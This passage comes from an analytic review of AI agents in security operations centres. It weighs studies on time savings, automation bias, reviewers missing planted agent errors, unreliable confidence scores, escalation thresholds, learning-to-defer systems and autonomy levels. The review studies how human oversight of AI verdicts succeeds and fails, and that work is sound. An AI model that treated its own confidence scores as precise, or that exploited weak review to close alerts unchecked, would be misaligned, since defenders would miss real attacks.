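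*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case at a multinational company. Two researchers spent six months with a SOC and neighbouring security teams, 18 participants in all, and built three tools with them. One tool wrote SIEM queries. Analysts disliked its first version, which drew almost entirely on examples from the security vendor's website and filled queries with generic or invented values. The researchers then added a separate box for pasting in logs, and the SOC's director told analysts to contribute examples from their own investigations. After that, the analysts reported using the tool more.

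The analysts continued to treat the tool's output as provisional, and judged the tool partly by whether checking that output took more effort than the tool saved. But Hahn and colleagues did not measure whether the tools made the analysts faster or more accurate, and two of them also worked on the university study, so their findings only weakly confirm it. The director's instruction may have mattered as much as the new examples.

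### Did the agent save time?

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent cut the time its three main users spent on a ticket by 30 to 50 per cent. Before the trial, they asked each analyst how long a ticket took by hand. During the trial, they recorded the time from loading a ticket into the agent to closing it. Afterwards, they asked the analysts how much time they thought they had saved.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the agent | Analyst's estimate for manual work | Saving the analyst reported |
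|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes | About half |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for an unfamiliar case | About 40 per cent |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes for a routine ticket, 20 to 30 for a complex one | 10 minutes a ticket |

Only the times with the agent were measured, and the times without it are estimates. The saving for A2 ranges from almost nothing to half, depending on which end of the analyst's own estimate is used. A5 took more than twice as long with the agent as the estimate for a routine ticket, and the only evidence of a saving is what the analyst said afterwards.

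The recorded times include periods when an analyst was interrupted or had gone home, which makes the agent look slower than it was. Analysts may also have given the agent easier tickets, which would make it look faster. No one knows which error is larger, so the true saving could be higher or lower than the estimate.

A smaller test by the same team timed the work both with and without the agent. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, published in February 2026, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou describe a test on eight tickets. For each ticket, one of the two researchers did the work twice, once by hand and once with an earlier version of the agent. They report that the agent cut the time by about 40 per cent. The order made a great difference, however, because whoever repeats a ticket already knows what is in it. On the four tickets they first did by hand, the average fell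 from about 16 minutes to 7 with the agent. On the four they first did with the agent, the work took 10 minutes with the agent and slightly longer by hand.

Counting only first attempts, the four tickets done by hand took about 16 minutes on average, and the four done with the agent took about 10. The agent seems likely to save time, but the size of the saving is still a guess because the data come from only eight tickets and the two people who had built the agent. Neither study measured whether the faster work was equally accurate.

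### Reliance on the agent

Towards the end of the university study, A2 told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." That is a good result for its builders, but it is also close to what practitioners elsewhere said they feared most.

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* reports on interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. The practitioners rated five risks of using language models in a SOC. In almost every interview, they rated over-reliance highest, above invented information, because it could lead a team to miss a real attack. A few admitted that they did not always check a model's output.

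One SOC manager described how people get into the habit of skipping reviews. The model works well, so they skip one. Nothing goes wrong, so they skip the next, until the model is making decisions that nobody chose to hand over. Others mentioned time pressure, fatigue, lack of experience, and feeling less ownership of a decision shared with a machine.

These are opinions, mostly from Western Europe, and the researchers themselves had put over-reliance on the list of risks. The interviews are good evidence of what worries people who run SOCs, but they do not show how often analysts stop checking. Few of the proposed safeguards were in place. Nearly all the practitioners suggested giving the model relevant documents from the organisation's own records with each question, but only one reported doing so. Those documents might have given it information about the nightly backups.

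A majority wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. The university's agent was similarly cautious on the 40 tickets it labelled uncertain, and analysts closed most of them as benign based on what they already knew. Whether a cautious model catches more attacks depends on what people do with the decisions it leaves to them.

Analysts in one study rarely asked a model for a verdict. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts put to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked for eSentire, a company that monitors its customers' networks and helped to fund the research. The model had no access to the SOC's systems. In 31 per cent of the queries, analysts asked about commands, typically what a line of code found on a machine would do, and in 22 per cent they wanted help with writing. They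 asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4 per cent.

Singh and colleagues infer that analysts prefer evidence to recommendations and want to keep the decision for themselves. CSIRO, the Australian science agency that also funded the work, gives the same interpretation in its *AI cybersecurity study* and plans a follow-up with two years of data. The data do not fully support this inference. GPT-4 could not see the logs, so it lacked the information to judge an alert, and analysts would have known that. When they asked what a command did, it often pointed out suspicious behaviour anyway, so they could get an opinion without requesting one. Use was also very uneven, with one analyst making about 600 queries and many others only a few each. The study did not measure whether the answers were right or improved anyone's decisions.

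The university's agent put a verdict in every draft, so even an analyst who would never have asked GPT-4 whether an alert was malicious saw an answer before forming a view. The final verdict matched the agent's two thirds of the time.

That agent could not act on its verdicts, and the interviewed practitioners disagreed about whether any agent should. One analyst thought automated response was too risky. Another thought delay was more dangerous, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The chief information security officers, who oversee security for a whole organisation, argued that there are too many alerts to handle without automation. One of them, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, already used a language model in parts of the response, where it triaged alerts about accounts that log in from two distant places within an impossibly short time.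 The practitioners disagreed partly because they had different actions in mind. Locking an account by mistake inconveniences one person for a day, but a SOC manager gave the examples of isolating a critical server and blocking a business partner's domain, which can interrupt the work of the whole organisation.

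## Do analysts catch an agent's mistakes?

Nobody knows whether the analysts at the university SOC would have noticed if an agent had wrongly called an attack benign. A researcher can test this by planting errors in an agent's verdicts and comparing analysts who see those verdicts with analysts who work alone. The comparison is necessary because people miss some attacks even without an agent.

### Automation bias

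Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, without enough checking. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by locking an employee's account because an agent mistook a mail program for an intruder. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it. Accepting an agent's mistaken verdict that an attack is benign is also an error of omission, even though the verdict is advice, because the attack goes unanswered.

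Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) measured both kinds of error in 120 medical students prescribing for simulated patients. Each patient's list included one dangerous medicine. The researchers warned the students that software alerts were occasionally wrong and gave them a drug reference to check. Students missed 49 per cent of the dangerous medicines without the software and 8 per cent when its alerts were correct. When the software ignored the dangerous medicine and warned about a safe one, they missed 78 per cent. They also withheld the safe medicine 64 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent without the software.

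Experienced people catch more of an AI's mistakes but still miss many. The same review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The most experienced readers rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced rated 80 per cent and 20 per cent correctly.

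*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weaker automation bias, or none, in other experiments where experts did tasks that matched their real work. Many of the studies that found strong bias paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake. Results from students and online workers may therefore not apply to security analysts.

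### Microsoft's trial of its phishing agent

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested professional analysts on one of their ordinary tasks. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The agent assesses emails that employees have reported as possible phishing, meaning messages that trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files.

The trial had 167 analysts from outside the company. Each sorted 25 real emails into malicious and non-malicious, using screenshots, lists of links and the text of each message. Payment for work done in good faith ranged from 35 to 85 dollars, depending on speed and accuracy. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

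- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The informed group (56) saw the agent's verdicts and short explanations, with the emails it called malicious at the front of the queue.
- The blind group (59) had the emails in the same order as the informed group, but did not know that an agent had sorted them.

The emails came from a collection of 93, of which 11 were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono had to create errors. In each queue, Bono gave one malicious email a benign verdict, supported by an explanation written for a similar harmless email, and gave one harmless email a malicious verdict. The other 23 verdicts were correct. Bono told the informed group that the agent's malicious verdicts were right about 80 per cent of the time and its benign verdicts about 95 per cent, which matched the actual rates in the queue.

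In the headline result, analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. Bono calculated this figure by assuming that the agent makes no errors, that 11.8 per cent of emails are malicious, and that analysts see only the emails the agent flags. The informed group actually went through the whole queue, so the calculation uses only its work on the flagged emails. The factor falls to 3.1 for an agent with 80 per cent precision (the share of its malicious verdicts that are right) and 80 per cent recall (the share of malicious emails it finds) when 20 per cent of emails are malicious.

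Bono attributes 83 per cent of the gain to the shorter, reordered queue and 17 per cent to the verdicts and explanations. The queue's large share is mostly arithmetic. If 11.8 per cent of emails are malicious, removing all the harmless ones makes malicious emails 8.5 times as common in the queue, even if the analyst works exactly as before. The measure also leaves out malicious emails that the agent wrongly closes. Its formula includes the agent's precision but not its recall, so an agent that missed half the malicious emails could score as well as one that missed none.

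With an agent at 80 per cent precision and recall, however, the agent and analysts together found 70 per cent of all malicious emails, including those the agent missed, while the control group found 79 per cent. After Bono adjusted for experience, the gap was 4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But the agent reduced false alarms, raising the share of emails called malicious that were malicious from 42 to 88 per cent.

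For supervision, the most important results are the errors that analysts made after each kind of verdict.

| Agent's verdict | Error by the analyst | Informed group | Control group | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | Called the email harmless | 12% | 18% | No |
| Malicious, wrong | Called the email malicious | 54% | 48% | No |
| Benign, correct | Called the email malicious | 14% | 35% | Yes |
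| Benign, wrong | Called the email harmless | 46% | 17% | Yes |

When the agent wrongly labelled a malicious email harmless, 46 per cent of informed analysts missed it, compared with 17 per cent of the control group. Each analyst saw one such email, so about 26 of the 56 informed analysts missed it, compared with 9 of the 52 in the control group. The informed analysts could recognise these attacks, since they missed only 12 per cent of malicious emails when the agent's verdict was right.

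Wrong malicious verdicts made no significant difference. Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp them, and notes that informed analysts spent 53 per cent more time on malicious emails than the control group. The conclusion is plausible and fits the university SOC, where Banstola and colleagues saw analysts overrule malicious verdicts but never benign ones. But each analyst saw only one planted error, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The control group also called nearly half of these harmless emails malicious without any prompting.

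The order of the queue may explain some of the 46 per cent. In the informed group, the planted miss was the only malicious email among the last 20, and people may stop expecting an attack after a long run of harmless messages. In the control group, it could appear anywhere in the queue. The blind group saw the emails in the same order as the informed group but without the verdicts, so its miss rate would help separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts. Bono gives these error rates only for the informed and control groups.

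### Should anyone review what the agent calls harmless?

Microsoft's product uses a resolve-benign rule, closing the emails it judges harmless and showing analysts only the rest. Bono argues that the trial supports this rule, because analysts who review benign verdicts mostly agree with them and so add little.

The result is at least as good a reason to hide the verdict from reviewers as it is to abolish the review. The analysts agreed with the verdict so often because they could see it. In the control group, which could not see it, 83 per cent caught the same kind of malicious email.

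The informed analysts also had good reason to agree. They knew that only about 5 per cent of benign verdicts were wrong, and their own judgement was far from perfect. Analysts in the control group called 83 per cent of the planted malicious emails malicious, but also 35 per cent of the harmless ones. Suppose an analyst with the same error rates thinks an email looks malicious after the agent has called it harmless. The chance that the analyst is right is

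(0.05 × 0.83) / (0.05 × 0.83 + 0.95 × 0.35) ≈ 0.11.

Whether an 11 per cent chance justifies overruling the agent depends on the cost of each error. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use the standard rule, which is to escalate when the probability of an attack is at least

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack).

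Bono's scoring gave four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless one, so calling an email malicious scored more on average only if the chance that it was malicious exceeded 1/5, or 20 per cent. An average analyst would therefore have scored more by accepting the agent's benign verdict, even when the email looked suspicious. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9 per cent, and the same analyst should overrule the agent. Some of what looks like automation bias in the trial was probably a sensible response to its incentives, but the same behaviour would be a mistake in a SOC where a missed attack matters much more than it did in the trial.

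A worked case shows what a full review would achieve. Take 1,000 reported emails, 118 of them malicious, and an agent with 80 per cent precision and recall. It flags 118 emails, of which 94 are malicious, and closes 882, of which about 24 are malicious. The trial's error rates and times then give these estimates:

| Work by analysts | Time | Malicious emails found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
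| Check the 118 flagged emails | About 5 hours | 83 of 94 | 13 |
| Review the 882 closed emails, seeing the verdicts | About 27 hours | 13 of 24 | 120 |
| Review the 882 closed emails without the verdicts | About 35 hours | 20 of 24 | 300 |

The times depend on how one reads an inconsistent table in Bono's paper. It gives the informed group's times as 2.8 seconds for a malicious email, 1.8 for a harmless one and 50.5 for the "full corpus". Nobody could examine an email's files in two seconds. The figures are consistent if the first two are minutes per email and the third is minutes per queue, since 5 malicious emails at 2.8 minutes each and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 take 50 minutes. If 50.5 is instead seconds per email, reviewing the 882 closures would take only about 12 hours.

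On the more likely reading, an analyst finds a malicious email about every four minutes when reviewing the flagged emails and every two hours when reviewing the closed ones. Bono is right that reviewing everything is a poor use of time, and it would be a far worse use where attacks are as rare as in the NCSA's alerts.

But a SOC that reviews nothing leaves a fifth of the malicious emails in place and has no way to notice if the agent starts missing more. Instead of reviewing everything or nothing, analysts can check a sample of closures, or managers can plant test attacks. Based on the last two rows of the table, the agent's verdicts should probably be hidden during such checks. Reviewers would find about 50% more malicious emails, but they would also raise more than twice as many false alarms.

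### Good advice that people ignore

People also reject advice that is right, so making analysts distrust the agent would not solve the problem. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied 58 non-experts at CSIRO, of whom 34 judged emails and 24 judged network traffic records. Each person judged half of the cases alone and half with a language model. In 28 cases, people corrected a wrong answer after the model gave the right one. In 8, they dropped a right answer for the model's wrong one, and in 14 they kept a wrong answer although the model was right.

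Working with a model helped people most on network traffic, where the share of intrusions they caught rose from 59 to 75 per cent. GPT-4, the model used in that task, caught only half on its own, so people did not simply copy it. However, everyone in that task worked alone first and with the model second, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Each person judged only four traffic samples or six emails, and the email task used Llama 2 7B, which was a weak model even at the time.

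*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports another experiment, in which people who overruled an AI were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. A useful remedy therefore has to help analysts tell the agent's right verdicts from its wrong ones. If it only makes them disagree with the agent more often, they will catch more of its errors but also add their own.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

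Delaying the machine's answer is one way to make people think for themselves. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 online workers chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to cut carbohydrates. They had help from a simulated AI that recognised the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click to see the suggestion.

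When the AI was wrong, people who saw its answer at once followed it 64 per cent of the time, and those in the forcing groups 48 per cent. The share who found the right ingredient was 8 per cent among those who saw the answer at once and 27 per cent in the forcing groups. But 49 per cent of people who worked without the AI got these items right, so forcing removed only part of the harm. Across all items, including those the AI got right, the forcing groups did no better than the people who saw its answer at once.

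Asking people to judge a case before they see an AI's assessment does little good if they then abandon their own judgement. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people to judge defendants from witness statements, with an AI that was wrong about one case in three. When the AI was wrong, 66 per cent of those who judged before seeing its assessment were right, compared with 37 per cent of those who had already seen it. After the first group saw the AI's assessment and could change their answers, only 43 per cent were right, which was not significantly better than the 34 per cent in the other group.

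Results from professional settings are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing methods did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements of violence risk. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a trial in which an AI's opinion improved doctors' diagnoses whether it came before or after their own, so advice can still help when it is held back until people have formed their own view.

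A stricter method does not let the analyst revise the first judgement. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a person and an AI decide separately, and a second person decides only if they disagree. This was more accurate than giving the AI's advice to one person, across ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions in fields such as medical diagnosis and detecting misinformation. It was also more accurate than advice with explanations, except where people were no more accurate than a coin flip.

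None of the fields was security, and the method takes a lot of analyst time. A first analyst would need about 39 hours to judge the 1,000 emails above. At the control group's error rates, that analyst would disagree with the agent on about 350, and a second analyst would have to settle those. A SOC could do this for a small set of important cases, but not for its whole queue.

### Showing the evidence

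Evidence helps when checking it is easier than doing the task again. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only under that condition. This may be why the screenshots in the university SOC were useful, since an analyst can read a reputation page in seconds. It may also partly explain why benign verdicts get less scrutiny. A malicious verdict usually rests on something specific, such as a link to a fake login page, while a benign verdict often rests on the agent having found nothing, which an analyst has to search again to check.

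Links to sources may also help analysts catch an agent's mistakes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a question-answering experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the model listed its sources.

Prose explanations have helped less. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people became more confident after reading an AI's explanation, but their accuracy stayed at about 49 per cent. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, more detailed advice and explanations changed how often people followed the AI, but did not help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

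The most favourable result for explanations comes from medicine. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. This may be partly because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned in steps. On cases where its answers were equally accurate in every format, the step-by-step version had no clear advantage.

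The format of GPT-4's answer still mattered when the answer was wrong. Radiologists who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses followed a wrong first choice in 63 to 80 per cent of cases, compared with about 30 per cent for those who saw the reasoning and 25 to 31 per cent for those who saw little more than a diagnosis. An agent that ranks several explanations for an alert could also make analysts more likely to accept a wrong first explanation.

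An assistant can also show evidence without giving a verdict. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) built one, *ContextBuddy*, that suggests what information to check for an alert, such as packet counts, and shows the evidence for and against each type of attack. In a test with 13 people who were not security analysts, accuracy rose by 21.1 per cent and the time per alert fell by 24 per cent. The paper's other results come from simulated analysts, which also supplied the assistant's training data because records of real investigations were scarce.

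Analysts can't rubber-stamp a verdict if the assistant doesn't give one. But an assistant that chooses what they look at can still mislead them by leaving out an important record. Without verdicts, a SOC would also lose most of the time savings in Microsoft's trial, which came from letting the agent's verdicts decide what analysts saw.

### Stating confidence

A confidence score is easy to add, but there is little evidence that it helps people catch errors. In *To Trust or to Think*, people who saw the AI's confidence when it was uncertain did no better than those who saw only the explanation. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research in which people accepted high-confidence advice more often but made no better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. Hedged wording made people accept less advice but did not make them more accurate.

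Confident wording can lead people to follow a model when it is wrong. In the email task run by Tariq and colleagues, the odds that people followed the model were almost five times as high when it stated its answer firmly. An agent's stated confidence can also be badly wrong, as it was for the harmless mail login in ALERT-BENCH.

Even an accurate score can lead to a bad decision if analysts do not consider the cost of missing an attack. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, an analyst should escalate an alert with a 10 per cent chance of being an attack. Displaying that alert as "90 per cent likely to be harmless" encourages the analyst to close it. Chowdhury and Tanvir propose a display that corrects the score and recommends an action based on these costs. In their simulation it greatly reduced the cost of errors, but they replaced the analysts with fixed rules, such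 as escalating only when the uncorrected score was at least 0.7. The benefit therefore depends on their assumption about how analysts respond to a score, which they did not test on people.

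## Which cases should reach a human?

A SOC that lets an agent close alerts has to decide in advance which ones a person should see. Under the resolve-benign rule, this depends only on the agent's verdict. A more careful policy is also based on how much damage a missed attack would do and how reliable the agent is on that kind of case.

### What makes a case risky

The more valuable a system or account is, the more damage a missed attack can do, so an alert about an administrator's account deserves more attention than the same alert about a visitor's laptop. But attackers often start with something unimportant. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which attackers sent phishing emails to a port's office staff and moved from there to an engineering workstation on the network that ran the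 port's machinery. A rule that escalated only alerts about the workstation would have missed the start of that attack.

Novelty matters because an agent's record on familiar attacks is a poor guide to its performance on new ones. *A²C* (Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier on five types of network attack. It scored 99.5 per cent on those types, but 33.4 per cent once the test included 17 types that were not in its training data. The data came from 1999, and a steep drop was inevitable because the classifier could only choose among the types it was trained on. But a modern system had the same weakness in Canale's simulated company. The complete pipeline, with Gemini 4 as the last stage, found 57 to 61 per cent of attacks in the main tests, but only 17 per cent of attacks of types withheld during tuning.

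An uncertain verdict is the most obvious reason to send a case to an analyst, but models differ greatly in how often they give one. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, the model Gemma had only the alert and the results of one overview search in some tests. It judged every case in those tests benign, often without justification, so a SOC that escalated only uncertain verdicts would have sent none of them to an analyst.

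Missing local knowledge is harder to detect because the agent's records don't show the gap. A SOC can look for such gaps by counting how often analysts change the verdicts for each alert type. At the university SOC, for example, analysts often changed the verdicts on tunnel alerts. Alerts like these need human review until someone adds the missing knowledge to a source the agent can search.

### The escalation threshold

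A simple rule combines these considerations. Let *p* be the chance that an alert comes from an attack, *M* the cost of missing that attack, *r* the cost of a human review, and *c* the reviewer's catch rate (the share of attacks the reviewer recognises).

Closing the alert without a review has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. A review costs *r*, and the reviewer still misses some attacks, so the expected cost is *r* + (1 − *c*) × *p* × *M*. The review is worthwhile when the second amount is smaller than the first, which happens when

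*p* > *r* / (*c* × *M*).

Suppose a review costs 20 dollars and a missed attack costs 200,000 dollars. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts caught 83 per cent of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly classified as harmless when they could not see its verdict, and 54 per cent when they could. At those rates, a review is worth its cost if the probability of an attack exceeds 20 / 166,000, or about 0.012 per cent, when the verdict is hidden, and 20 / 108,000, or about 0.019 per cent, when it is shown. The costs are only illustrative, and they affect the result far more than the catch rate does.

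| Cost of a missed attack | Threshold at an 83% catch rate | Threshold at a 54% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 dollars | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 200,000 dollars | 0.012% | 0.019% |
| 2 million dollars | 0.0012% | 0.0019% |

The threshold for sending a case to a human is higher when the reviewer is worse, because a review that is likely to repeat the agent's mistake is less useful.

The rule leaves out the cost of the reviewer's own false alarms. Suppose each one costs another 100 dollars, perhaps because someone needlessly locks an employee's account. In Bono's trial, analysts who did not see the verdict called 35 per cent of harmless emails malicious, while those who saw a correct benign verdict did so for 14 per cent. Including this cost raises both thresholds to just over 0.03 per cent and almost removes the difference between them. Hiding the verdict from reviewers is therefore most useful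 when a missed attack is very expensive or a false alarm is cheap to correct.

At a threshold of 0.012 per cent, a person should look at any alert with more than about a one in 8,300 chance of coming from an attack. At the NCSA, about one alert in 13,000 came from a successful attack, so an average alert there would fall just below the threshold and a slightly suspicious one would be above it.

*M* is also hard to set, because one break-in can trigger many alerts, as the database attack at the NCSA did. The full cost of a missed attack applies only to an alert that is the SOC's last chance to notice the attack, and nobody knows at the time which alert that is.

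The rule also assumes that the SOC can buy as many reviews as it wants. If its analysts are already busy, each review displaces another, so its true cost is higher than 20 dollars. The SOC should then rank cases by *p* × *c* × *M* per minute of review and work down the list until the analysts run out of time.

### Why an agent's confidence is not precise enough

No agent's confidence estimates are nearly precise enough for this threshold. An agent that is 90 per cent sure an alert is harmless leaves a 10 per cent chance of an attack, which is more than 800 times the threshold. Even 99.9 per cent confidence would not be enough. A SOC that took these numbers literally would have to send almost every alert to a person.

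In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, the instructions for AIDA's Judge reserve a confidence of 0.8 or more for verdicts that the evidence directly supports. That is a sensible way to grade evidence, but it does not show how often those verdicts will be wrong, so a score of 0.8 should not be read as a one-in-five chance of error.

A SOC could try to measure the real error rate. If people investigated 25,000 alerts that the agent had closed and found no attacks, the SOC could be 95 per cent sure that fewer than 0.012 per cent of the alerts the agent closed were attacks. At 20 dollars per alert, this would cost 500,000 dollars, and the estimate would hold only if the investigators missed nothing. The SOC would also have to repeat the work after a change of model or a new kind of attack.

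Confidence scores have failed at much lower precision than this. When Canale let a model close any alert that it called benign with a confidence of at least 0.7, the model closed 31 to 44 per cent of the attacks it was shown, removing them from the analysts' queue. A stricter policy, which required a confidence of 0.9 and a risk score below 0.9, returned only about a third of those attacks to the queue.

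SOCs therefore need rules based on facts that do not depend on the agent's judgement, such as the machine involved and the type of alert. A SOC might send a person every alert about an administrator's account, every alert from a detection rule less than a month old, and every alert the agent would otherwise close after finding no records.

In Canale's final design, fixed rules sent analysts 80 per cent of the attacks that the earlier stages had detected, whatever the model concluded. Analysts still received only 5.8 false alarms a day. However, the same design performed poorly on withheld attack types, so rules written for known attacks are not enough.

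### Learning which alerts to hand over

A SOC could train a system to decide which cases to pass to a person, instead of writing all the rules by hand. In this approach, called learning to defer, one model makes a prediction and a second component decides whether to accept it or ask a human. In most versions, the second component doesn't change after training, so it may keep sending analysts the same kind of harmless case.

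*Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that keeps learning, called L2DHF (learning to defer with human feedback). It uses conventional machine learning, not a language model. Four classifiers together label each alert critical, high, medium, low or normal. If an analyst has already settled a matching alert, the system reuses that answer. Otherwise, a component trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) either accepts the label or defers to the analyst. It uses the analyst's response to improve later decisions.

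The researchers tested L2DHF on two public datasets, using about 800,000 alerts from each, spread over 12 simulated weeks. One simulated analyst had 48 minutes of each hour for reviews. They compared L2DHF with the classifiers alone and with a fixed rule that deferred an alert whenever fewer than three of the four classifiers agreed.

| Dataset | Critical alerts labelled correctly by the classifiers alone | With the fixed rule | With L2DHF | Share of critical alerts that L2DHF had time to process |
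|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 84.1% | 86.4% | 97.7% | 99.7% |
| CICIDS2017 | 62.4% | 60.0% | 100% | 63% |

The perfect score on CICIDS2017 covers only the critical alerts the system processed before the analyst's time ran out. The other 37 per cent kept the classifiers' labels, so about 86 per cent of all critical alerts ended up with the right label, which is still a large improvement. The fixed rule barely helped on either dataset, probably in part because the classifiers often agreed on a wrong answer. Disagreement between models is an easy sign of uncertainty to measure, but it does not reveal mistakes they share.

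Jalalvand and colleagues also report that L2DHF's deferred alerts on UNSW-NB15 fell by 37 per cent over time, from 16 an hour in the first 500 hours to 10 an hour in the last 500. The fixed rule deferred far fewer alerts than L2DHF on that dataset but left more critical alerts with the wrong label. On CICIDS2017, L2DHF stayed at 13 deferred alerts an hour, compared with 16 for the fixed rule.

The test's main weakness is that the simulated analyst was always right, because its answers were the dataset's correct labels. Real analysts make mistakes, and L2DHF would learn from those too. If an analyst closed every tunnel alert because students use tunnels, the system would store that answer and apply it to later alerts with the same features. Analysts also see only the alerts that the system defers, so they cannot correct a wrong label that it accepts.

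Reinforcement learning can even make a system worse at triaging new types of attack. Canale used it to train a small language model. Before this training, the model closed 36 per cent of alerts for attack types it had not seen. Afterwards it closed more in all six training runs, between 43 and 86 per cent.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) presents a related method for financial fraud that accounts for unequal error costs and for how many cases each reviewer can handle. But reviewers there see only the cases that a first model has flagged, so better deferral cannot recover fraud that the first model missed.

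### Automate, augment or collaborate

Sometimes neither the machine nor the person can resolve a security case. Learning to defer does not allow for this, because it assumes that the person can resolve what the machine cannot. The A²C scheme (automate, augment and collaborate) adds a way to handle such cases.

A component called the rejector first checks whether an alert resembles those the system learned from. If it does, a classifier decides automatically. If not, the rejector passes the alert to an analyst, along with its reasons and other useful context, and the analyst decides. An analyst who is still unsure can investigate with an AI collaborator, each suggesting further searches, until the analyst reaches a decision. The choice between these three modes depends on who can resolve the case and doesn't take into account how much damage a mistake would do, so a SOC would have to factor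 in the value of the affected system separately.

Tariq and colleagues tested the scheme on three sets of images and the 1999 network data. On the network data, performance was 33.4 per cent with automation alone, 35.2 per cent when the system could also defer to the analyst, and up to 96.2 per cent with collaboration. Deferral added little because most of the unfamiliar attacks were of types the simulated analyst did not know either.

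The collaboration result depends mostly on an assumed success rate. The researchers set the rate at which an analyst and an AI solve hard cases together at 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent, rather than measuring it, and calculated the resulting performance. This was 96.2 per cent with a success rate of 100 per cent, and 65.7 per cent with a success rate of 50 per cent.

In a smaller test, GPT-4 acted as both the analyst and the collaborator. The pair scored up to 85.7 per cent on seven unfamiliar types of attack, but the test had only one example of each, and a recommendation to be cautious earned half a point. No human analyst took part in either test. The scheme is useful for thinking about how to divide the work, and Ndichu and colleagues use its three modes to classify research on alert screening, but these results do not show how well the scheme would work in a SOC.

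### Levels of autonomy

Mohsin and colleagues divide the work more finely, using five levels modelled on those for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the AI does | What analysts do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Handle every alert and response by hand |
| 1 | Ranks alerts and recommends actions | Make every decision |
| 2 | Prepares responses and carries them out after approval | Approve or reject important actions |
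| 3 | Handles defined tasks by itself, such as removing phishing emails | Watch, and deal with uncertain or new cases |
| 4 | Manages most of the work, including recovery after an attack | Set policy and audit decisions |

One SOC can use several levels at once. Mohsin and colleagues suggest high autonomy for blocking an internet address already known to be malicious, moderate autonomy for sorting phishing emails, and low autonomy for investigating an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. They also give a formula for the right amount:

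autonomy = 1 − (λ₁ × complexity + λ₂ × risk) × (1 − trust).

Complexity, risk and trust each range from 0 to 1, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the influence of complexity and risk. Trust depends on the system's explainability, past performance and uncertainty.

The formula is seriously flawed because enough trust cancels out any amount of risk. For the most complex and risky task possible, with both weights at 0.5 and trust at 0.9, autonomy comes out at 0.9, which is level 4. Under the escalation threshold, by contrast, the more damaging a mistake would be, the lower the chance of attack that justifies review. The levels clearly describe what a SOC has delegated, but the formula is a poor guide for deciding what to delegate.

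The researchers illustrated the levels with an assistant called CyberAlly, which they built on a GPT model and trained on simulated incidents. Four attackers and ten defenders took part in exercises on a simulated port with 55 virtual machines. The attackers targeted water-depth sensors, a conveyor belt for iron ore and driverless trains. CyberAlly began at level 1, where analysts checked all its output. It later moved to level 2, and to level 3 for some low-risk tasks.

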